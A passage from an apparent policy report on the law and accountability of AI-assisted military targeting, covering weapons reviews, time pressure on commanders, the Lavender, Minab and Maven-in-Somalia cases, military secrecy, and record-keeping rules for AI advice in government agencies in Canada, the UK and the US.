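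Agreements between rival powers are vaguer still. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI.

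Bessent described the agreement in an interview with CNBC. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. In November 2024, both governments had put in writing a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even if it were binding, Bessent's version would require little of a commander who receives AI advice, because she would be "involved" even if she pressed a button after two seconds. It is also unclear whether an air strike on a farm depot would count as a major military action.

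### Whether advice needs a weapons review

Some lawyers want to examine targeting software before any commander uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires countries to review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The requirement binds countries that joined the treaty, including the United Kingdom, Australia and Denmark. The United States has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. The dispute is over whether software that only gives advice counts as a means or method of warfare.

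The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska thinks it sometimes does. As Trabucco and Larsen summarise her proposal, she would consider whether the system could make it harder for a country to comply with the law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it produces intelligence that people can act on, and whether it is meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield. The software that recommended the depot would meet all four criteria. A program that schedules fuel deliveries would probably fail at least the last.

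Trabucco and Larsen reply that Klonowska overlooks the testing that armed forces already do when they buy a system, and they suggest adding a legal review designed for software that isn't a weapon. They concede that without a weapons review a system may get less scrutiny under the law of war, and that much of the buying process is closed to the public. Another objection is that lawyers can't judge the software apart from the way a headquarters uses it, because a recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it. But a rifle also harms nobody until a person uses it, and reviewers assess it by its normal and intended use.

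Klonowska's argument is the stronger one for software that recommends targets. Ordinary testing might show that the software finds depots reliably, but it would take a lawyer to ask whether it distinguishes a wounded soldier, whom the law protects, from an active one, or whether its display gives a commander the facts she needs to judge proportionality. Whether this is called an Article 36 review matters less. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

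Model updates make any review harder. Wood and Hamilton explain that armed forces have good reason to retrain their models on fresh battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to work out. If a supplier updates its model every two weeks and a review takes eight weeks, the model will be four versions ahead by the time the review ends.

Wood and Hamilton would place legal and military advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of at the end. That should catch some problems early. But the companies could decide how much to use the advisers, and the advisers would add no oversight. Someone independent would still have to approve the result.

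A workable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of difficult cases, such as ambulances, surrendering soldiers and farm vehicles at dusk, after every update. The lawyers would start a new review only if the results got worse or the staff began using the system for something new. Somebody has to know that the model changed, and the White House memorandum helps by requiring that no company be able to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Australia's policy tells staff to seek legal advice throughout a system's life on whether a review is necessary, but this instruction applies only to AI in weapon systems.

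### Ninety seconds to decide

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, imagines an Australian commander deciding whether to authorise a strike. At 2:47 in the morning, a coalition partner's AI model recommends striking one of seven targets on a list, with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, whom she has never met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's pattern of life. She has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise her.

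She asks him whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. He takes two seconds to answer. She then makes up a question for the partner's intelligence staff, gets a reply and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but she thinks about it for six months. The article's point is that she had to invent a procedure on the spot and was lucky that it was a good one.

She would first need to know what the 0.94 measures, which the article never explains. Even if it is an accurate probability, it is less reassuring for a whole list. If all seven targets had the same score and the errors were independent, there would be a 35% chance that at least one was wrong (1 − 0.94⁷).

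The Cove proposes five procedures that units could adapt. In the confidence call-and-response, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. A bias flag marks targets that come from a partner's system, a recently updated model or data of unknown origin. The flag requires more documentation but doesn't stop the strike. For the second pair of eyes, another officer must agree to any strike that is above a set level of risk or based on a partner's recommendation. The legal officer works through a script of five questions. Finally, every strike based on AI advice produces a record of the model, the score and the checks, and this record can trigger a review.

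Timing them shows which ones fit. The estimates below assume that people speak at about 150 words a minute and that the second officer needs a short briefing.

| Procedure | Time used within the ninety seconds |
|---|---|
| Call-and-response | 15 seconds |
| Bias flag | None, if staff attach it beforehand |
| Second pair of eyes | 20 seconds |
| Legal script | 30 seconds to ask, 25 to answer |
| Review afterwards | None |

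That adds up to exactly ninety seconds, which leaves the commander no time to look at the target or think. The main problem is the script, whose five questions total 76 words. Reading them aloud would use up the legal officer's thirty seconds before anyone had answered. The Cove presents all five procedures as drafts, and suggests a shorter call-and-response for urgent strikes and a time limit for the second officer.

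The procedures fit the available time much better if units do most of the work before the clock starts. The partner's staff had been studying this target for sixteen hours. During that time, the legal officer could have established whether Australian rules of engagement allowed the strike, where the model's data came from, and what independent evidence supported the target. The second officer could have read the file. The commander's question about whose standard applied should have been answered before she left Australia. In the last ninety seconds, they would then have needed to check only what had changed, such as whether the same man was still in the building and whether any civilians had arrived.

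Reading the score back shows that the commander heard "0.94", but not that she has reason to believe it, and saying the number aloud may make it sound more authoritative. The article warns more generally that an officer can follow every step of a procedure without thinking clearly. It would be better for the operator to read out the strongest reason for doubt.

Australia's policy requires someone to document the limits of any AI its forces use, but a partner country may refuse to disclose the limits of its model. No procedure followed by the people using the model can solve this, so the time to find out what the partner will disclose is when the two countries agree to share the system.

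### When there is no time to explain

Commanders sometimes have no time to examine the reasons for a recommendation. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and an army that stops to read a page of reasons may lose its guns to a faster enemy. The number of recommendations can be as much of a problem as the pace. If a system produces 200 a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 67 hours a day, the full-time work of more than eight officers. Trabucco and Larsen warn that this volume could overwhelm a staff, particularly in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the normal planning process.

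One option is to explain the system to commanders in advance. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders learn how developers trained and tested a system and what its risks are. A commander who has spent a day learning, for example, that a system mistakes grain trailers for rocket launchers at dusk can use that knowledge in two seconds. This is the best answer for urgent decisions, but like a good track record, it only helps her judge when errors are likely, not whether the system has misidentified the target in front of her.

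Armed forces could also restrict AI advice on targets to deliberate targeting, where staff plan strikes ahead and have time to check. They could make an exception for narrow defensive tasks that they can test thoroughly, such as shooting down incoming missiles. But commanders would lose the help when their staffs were busiest, and an enemy launcher that escaped might kill people the next day. A less strict rule would allow AI to point out an urgent target but require evidence from another source before anyone attacked it.

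The source of the deadline also matters. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, the commander really does have only ninety seconds. If the drone watching the depot is low on fuel, or the headquarters has promised to approve a certain number of strikes an hour, the commander can often wait for another opportunity. The law requires only feasible precautions, but a headquarters that created the time pressure itself would struggle to argue that checking wasn't feasible.

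A real shortage of time can excuse a commander for not making a check, but she still lacks the information it would have given her. If she can't tell whether the depot holds shells or grain, Additional Protocol I requires her to presume that it holds grain and not attack it.

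## Accounting for military strikes in which AI was used

After a strike goes wrong, survivors, legislators and investigators may ask what part AI played and whether anyone checked its advice. The armed forces hold nearly all the records needed to answer these questions and have released very few. In Gaza, Iran and Somalia, outsiders have good evidence that a military used AI in its targeting, but much less evidence of how AI affected any particular strike.

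### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, that the Israeli military had relied heavily on an AI system called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. By the officers' account, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly, and officers often approved a name after about 20 seconds. If those figures are right, up to about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

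The military acknowledged that Lavender existed but denied that it worked this way. According to The Cove, the military called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", said that such systems help human analysts but don't replace them, and dismissed the figures as "baseless in fact".

In both accounts, software combines intelligence about people and a human decides whether to attack. A database can have as much influence as a more autonomous system if the officers who consult it approve nearly every name. The two sides' main disagreement is about the number of names, the error rate, the time officers spent and the rules they followed.

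Little has come out since then to settle the dispute. Lawyers and military scholars debated Lavender through 2024 and 2025, largely on the basis of the same reporting. In January 2025, Peter Layton argued in a piece for the British think tank RUSI that the way officers used Lavender showed automation bias. His conclusion is reasonable if the six officers are right, but it doesn't confirm their account.

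In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. The comparison leaves out unidentified fighters and doesn't show which of the dead Lavender had marked. But the report suggests that the military has a list it could use to check some of Lavender's results.

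A log of approvals would settle most of the argument, because it would show who approved each name, how long they took, which files they opened and how often they refused. If officers typically spent 20 minutes on a name and rejected a third of them, that would refute Abraham's account. If they mostly spent 20 seconds, that wouldn't prove any particular attack unlawful, because an officer might have studied the person's file the day before. The military would then have to produce the file. The Cove argues that the military has a problem either way, since even adequate procedures can't withstand independent review if nobody documented them.

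### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), while Iranian officials had earlier given a total of at least 175.

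By mid-October the Pentagon had published no findings, so most of what the public knew about its investigation came from officials speaking anonymously to journalists. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported their preliminary conclusion that the United States had hit the school by mistake. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which was running the war, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base, and the agency's data still labelled it a military target. Satellite images showed a fence built between 2013 and 2016, three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls.

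Investigators also considered whether AI was to blame. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources thought the compound had probably come from a list of targets the military had compiled over decades. Normally, people would have looked at the compound again in the last day or two before the strike.

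Reports in September attributed a larger role to AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review described by Bloomberg, which were old intelligence, a wrong classification, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays more details in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

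The AI system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and recommends weapons. It cut the time staff needed for work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at CENTCOM reportedly expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence on a target was out of date, but it gave no warning about Minab.

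The March and September reports can both be right. The mistaken label was years old and came from people who had failed to update a database. AI may still help explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last days before the strike, if staff trusted the software to make a check it wasn't making. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, which by his account was that reliance on AI was one of several causes.

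No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials have said Maven helped to identify the most important targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported instead that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Even if Claude did suggest about 1,000 targets, the school may not have been one of them.

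Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people missed. Adding the feature isn't an admission of fault, since companies often improve a product after an accident they didn't cause. But if the feature works as Palantir describes, software could have made the check that some CENTCOM staff thought it was already making.

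Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That is plausible if the system was instructed to make such checks. His argument is also a reason to find out what CENTCOM's staff had been told about Maven, since people who wrongly believe a machine is checking may check less themselves.

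Four kinds of record would settle most of what remains in dispute.

| Question | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did AI suggest the school or move it up the list? | The target's history in Maven and in the older target lists |
| Could reviewers see how old the intelligence was? | A copy of what their screens showed, and a log of the files they opened |
| Did anyone ask for a comparison of old and new images? | Requests to the agency that analyses satellite imagery |
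| Did staff have good reason to expect a warning from Maven? | Training material, user guides and Palantir's contract |

The first record matters most for the claim that AI selected the school. If the building was on a list with the same label and priority before the military had Maven, AI didn't select it. If Maven raised a minor site to the top of the list, AI would be partly responsible for the strike, even though people wrote the wrong label.

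In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It judged that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Under the reasonable commander standard, much depends on what the people who approved the strike knew or could have found out. The satellite images are good evidence of what they could have found out, but only internal records can show what information they had at the time.

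### Approval and control

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of military decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is about AI-supported targeting in general and doesn't establish what happened at Minab.

The Minab strike shows that people can approve a strike without having real control over it, whether or not AI chose the school. Officers at CENTCOM were responsible for checking the data they received, and military lawyers normally review the target lists. Former officials told Albergotti that the military would have removed the building from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The people who approved the strike could therefore have stopped it, but they apparently didn't know that the building was a school.

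Speed makes such failures more likely. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Supervision may still be possible at the first day's rate of one target every 86 seconds, because many teams can work at once and staff can study fixed targets long before a war. Twenty teams working around the clock could have given each of 1,000 targets almost half an hour, enough to compare two satellite images. The one person left on CENTCOM's civilian harm team could not have kept up, since checking 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take that person 83 hours.

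O'Connor reports that former officials think the AI systems mostly worked as programmed, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. If so, testing the software alone would have found nothing wrong. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

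To help Congress judge whether approving targets gave reviewers control over them, CENTCOM could report how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected in the first week, and why. Rejecting 80 out of 1,000, some because of nearby schools or clinics, would show that they exercised real judgement, even though they missed Minab. If they rejected none, either the lists were remarkably good or the reviews did very little.

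### Maven in Somalia

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to detect objects in drone video, well before it became the Palantir software that CENTCOM used in Iran. On 18 November 2026, the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm, published an investigation of Maven's early use by the journalist Namir Shabibi. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports, drawing on a book by Katrina Manson, that Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. The investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

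| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

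The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven is about nine of the 64 earlier strikes, and one in five is about 31 of the 153 later ones. With so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Deaths also tend to cluster, so one or two strikes with many deaths can change the average a lot.

Airwars' method also affects the numbers. *Back Again* (2023), a study of US strikes in Somalia, used sources including American and Somali news media, military statements, Amnesty International, replies to freedom of information requests and posts on Somali Twitter. It counted 329 likely US airstrikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245. Without Airwars, the public might never have heard of many of the other 84. But Airwars' count depends on people reporting strikes, so some of the apparent rise could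 reflect closer attention from journalists and campaigners. It could also miss deaths in remote areas in either period.

The investigation does not establish that Maven caused the rise, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded US special forces in Africa until June that year, told The Intercept (2019) that AFRICOM then carried out strikes it previously would not have. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that the new rules let AFRICOM kill anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, whether or not they threatened the United States. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military made more use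 of private contractors.

Airwars could separate these causes a little further with its existing data. The looser rules applied for about nine months before Maven arrived, and the investigation includes those months in its "before" period. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. A jump only after December would strengthen the case that Maven was the cause, although nine months of strikes would be a very small sample.

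The investigation found no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. It is also unclear how often false detections led to strikes, because a person watching the video might have dismissed them.

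The list of strikes in which Maven helped find or track the target remains classified. Even with that list, simply comparing civilian deaths in strikes that used Maven and strikes that didn't could mislead. If staff used Maven mostly for moving vehicles and relied on older methods for fixed camps, strikes that used it might kill more civilians because vehicles are harder targets. Investigators would need to compare similar strikes and know why staff had used Maven in some and not in others.

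The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians, but gave no figures for Somalia. Palantir may know little about the earliest strikes, because it joined the programme only after Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018.

More is publicly known about Maven's role in one strike in Syria than in any other. In October 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the attack killed two farm workers who were driving home from an olive press with a friend named Barakat, who lost an arm. The US military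 rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so the strike would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. But the detection didn't show that the men inside were fighters. A record of what the commander learned about the vehicle, and how long he had to consider it, would show whether he had any other reason to think they were. The public first learned that AI was involved from Manson's book in 2026, more than six years after the strike.

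### What closed reviews can see

Even when evidence is kept from the public, a military investigator can read classified logs, interview the people who approved a strike and ask a supplier to reconstruct what its software displayed. After an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, the Air Force's inspector general reviewed the classified evidence and gave reporters a summary. He found no breach of the law of war, but said that confirmation bias and poor communication had contributed to the mistake. An inspector general could give the public a similar account of a strike that involved AI, without revealing how the software works.

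Such reviews depend on the reviewer's independence. CENTCOM's commander promised in May to publish the Minab findings once the investigation was complete. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the investigation as independent, but an official quoted by CNN said CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and nobody had conducted a detailed analysis. The Pentagon's inspector general is further removed from the command, but US law lets the Secretary of Defense block the inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The President can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

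Congress can hold closed hearings, receive classified documents and issue subpoenas, but individual members have much less power than a committee. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Four months later, lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Democrats won November's elections and will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of the committees in January 2027.

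A standing legal duty to report can work better than a letter. In August 2026, in a report that Congress had required, the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that the report first became public through a leak. Congress could also require the Pentagon to state whether AI contributed to each strike that harmed civilians. The UN mission on Iran, by contrast, could examine the ruins and satellite images but could not compel the Pentagon to hand over its logs.

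Closed review still does little for the people a strike has harmed. A committee may learn exactly why a commander attacked Barakat's vehicle, but if the reasons are classified, the members can't lawfully tell Barakat. Voters have to trust that the reviewers asked the right questions, and can't easily tell a thorough inquiry from a superficial one.

### Reasons for secrecy

According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, AFRICOM said in 2017 that it had not announced some strikes because of operational security, the protection of its forces and diplomatic sensitivities. These are serious reasons. If Maven missed rocket launchers under wet netting and the Pentagon disclosed this, enemies would hide their launchers that way. Publishing details of an intercepted phone call could lead to an informant's death, and a host government might end its cooperation if it were publicly linked to a strike.

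There is also a case for keeping some testimony private even when it contains no military secrets, because an officer who expects her words to appear in a newspaper may be less willing to admit that she never opened the file. That is a good reason to withhold her interview transcript, but a weaker reason to withhold the finding that nobody opened the file.

The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't rely on denials they can't check. In 2019 U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day Amnesty International alleged that five of them had killed 14 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The Nation reported that AFRICOM rejected Amnesty's findings but said it could not explain why they were wrong, because its intelligence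 methods were secret. AFRICOM soon admitted that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians. By February 2020 it had still admitted only those two deaths, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

Airwars' estimate could be too high, and AFRICOM may have had intelligence showing that some of the dead were fighters. But when a military keeps its evidence secret, it cannot clear itself, and outsiders cannot show that it did wrong. AFRICOM has since become less open, and in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*.

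Secrecy is much easier to justify for some facts than for others. Iran already knows where the school was and when the wall went up, so it would gain little from learning that an American database was ten years out of date. American officials have also publicly praised Maven's role in the war, so it is hard to argue that disclosing whether staff used it for one strike would endanger anyone. A complete list of strikes that used AI would be riskier, because an enemy could use it to find where the software performed badly. The Pentagon could instead publish yearly totals of such strikes and of the civilians they killed, and give the full list to investigators with security clearances.

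Officials can also keep findings secret for reasons unrelated to security. In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the Minab findings until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest, although the report had been nearly finished for months. The election date does not affect whether releasing the findings would help Iran. Congress could make such delays harder by setting a deadline for an unclassified summary at the start of every inquiry into civilian deaths, before anyone knows whom the findings will embarrass.

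## Standards for recording the reasoning behind AI recommendations

A few internal files could settle most of the argument over the Minab school, if the military kept them. Civilian agencies have fewer reasons for secrecy, but they can only show a judge the records they have kept, so they have to decide what to record before they know which decisions people will challenge.

An agency that takes AI advice needs three kinds of record. A system record describes the AI system, including its training data, test results and any later changes. A recommendation record preserves one piece of advice, along with the prompt, data and model version that produced it. A decision record describes what the official did with that advice and why. In a welfare office that uses a fraud score, each record would help answer different questions.

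| Record | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| System | How often are the model's flags wrong? | Was this claimant's flag wrong? |
| Recommendation | What data about her did the model use? | Did the officer look at that data? |
| Decision | What did the officer check before stopping her payments? | Does the model treat similar claimants differently? |

Governments have written far more rules about system records than about the other two, probably because one system record can cover a million decisions. But even a perfect system record for ChatGPT would not have shown the court in the humanities grants case how two DOGE staff members had used it.

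### A dossier for each system

Caputo wants documents about an AI system to become part of the administrative record. A US federal agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopted a system that it would rely on to make rules or decide cases. The Dossier would have at least nine parts, shown here with entries that a welfare office might write.

| Part | Possible entry for a fraud score |
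|---|---|
| Role in decisions | Flags claims for officers, who reject 12% of the flags |
| Data | Ten years of investigations, mostly in three districts |
| Performance | Catches 90% of frauds; wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants, but 20% of those with dual nationality |
| Stress tests | Claimants can lower their scores by splitting deposits |
| Monitoring | Monthly count of correct flags, with a review if they fall below 20% |
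| Available explanations | Points for each input, which vary with the comparison group |
| Change log | Retrained in March on last year's claims |
| Responsible people | The head of fraud prevention, who alone can change the threshold |
| Supplier's limits | Supplier withholds the formula but lets auditors test the system |

Caputo would require much less for a low-stakes system, such as one that sorts mail. He would require agencies to describe what explanations they can produce and how those explanations can mislead, but he would not require every system to be explainable.

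The Dossier would also give people grounds to sue. A claimant could ask a court to overturn a decision because the agency never tested the system on people like her, or found a weakness and ignored it.

Caputo next proposes rules for updating models. An agency that amends a regulation usually has to publish the change and invite comments, but it can replace a model without telling anyone, even if the new model refuses many more claims. An agency that made a "material" change to a model would have to revise the Dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. To judge whether a change was material, the agency would consider the change's effects on outcomes, on the factors behind them and on different groups of people, and whether it altered the model's basic structure.

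An update's effect on groups is easy to miss when the overall approval rate doesn't change. Suppose a disability system approves 40% of 20,000 claims both before and after an update. Among 10,000 people with physical injuries, approvals rise from 40% to 46%. Among 10,000 with mental illnesses, they fall from 40% to 34%, so 600 more people in that group are denied.

Caputo suggests setting a threshold in advance for changes in outcomes. An agency could avoid reaching it by making many small updates. With a threshold of two percentage points, five updates that each cut the approval rate by 1.5 points would lower it by 7.5 points in total without the agency having to announce any of them. A better rule would compare each update with the last version the agency had announced.

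How much procedure a material change would require is less clear. Caputo describes his notice as less onerous than a full round of public comment. But in 2015 the Supreme Court barred judges from demanding more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act requires when agencies change their interpretive rules. Caputo answers that a material change in effect amends the underlying rule, so the Act's existing process for amendments should apply. For many regulations, that process is the full round of comment. An agency that faced a year of comments before each major update might keep using an inaccurate model to avoid the delay. The lighter notice would work better, but Congress would probably have to create it.

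Finally, Caputo proposes "deference to audit". If an agency had completed the Dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo prefers this to making agencies explain each AI output, because an agency can give a plausible explanation of an output without knowing what produced it.

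Passing an audit would show that a system performs as the agency claims, not that a particular decision was right. The welfare office could accurately document that 73% of its flags are wrong and pass the audit. If it then stopped someone's payments because of a flag alone, a court should still rule against it. Caputo's presumption would allow that ruling because it covers only the technical parts, but judges would have to assess the decision separately from the system's performance.

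The auditors must also be independent. Caputo proposes a combination of audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and a central reviewer for the most consequential systems, perhaps in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The President can dismiss inspectors general and the head of OMB, but GAO works for Congress, so its audit of a system the White House favoured would be more credible.

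### Rules already in force

Canada has required system records since 2019 under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers AI advice as well as automated decisions, because it applies to technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement. Before launching a system, a department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I to IV. Level I decisions have brief, usually reversible effects, while Level IV decisions often have permanent ones. The directive's 2023 text required at least one qualified expert to review a Level II or III system, and at least two to review a Level IV system. It also required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

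The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had to comply by 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists traceable data, publication of the assessment, and the expert review at Level II and above among the current duties. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that significant modifications require a new assessment. This rule resembles Caputo's trigger, but it gives the public no new chance to comment.

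Compliance is hard to judge from outside. By mid-2024, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The immigration department accounted for nearly half of those published, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* noted that year. In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems. Many of them are research projects or internal tools that may need no assessment, and nobody has published a list of the systems that do need one, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how many departments broke the rule. The government assembled the register partly from access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests it had no complete list of its own.

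*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described technical functions but obscured the staff's discretion, their training and how they handle uncertainty. Such an entry might show that an office uses a model to sort applications, but not whether officers ever overrule it.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. It became mandatory for central government departments after an announcement in February 2024. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Departments had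 also kept a promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that a department had overlooked.

In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the impact of each high-impact use of AI. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. Agencies must also test these systems before use, monitor them and train their operators. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply unless their Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish the assessments, so the public can find out that a high-impact system exists but not necessarily how it performed in tests.

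| | Canada | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover AI advice? | Yes | Yes, if the tool significantly influences decisions | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| What can the public read? | The impact assessment and a summary of any expert review | A record for each tool | An inventory entry |
| Must someone review the system before launch? | Yes, from Level II | Not under this standard | Yes, for high-impact uses |

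All three concentrate on the system. Canada also requires departments to document the decisions a system makes or supports, but its directive covers only decisions about individual clients. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2024) suggests that departments comply voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions. A model that helped an officer refuse a fishing permit would therefore need an assessment, but one that helped a minister close a fishery might not.

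### Preserving the recommendation

When an agency records a language model's recommendation, it should log the entire prompt, the full answer, the time, and the model's exact version and settings. The prompt includes the question the official typed, any emails or documents the software retrieved, and standing instructions that the official may never see.

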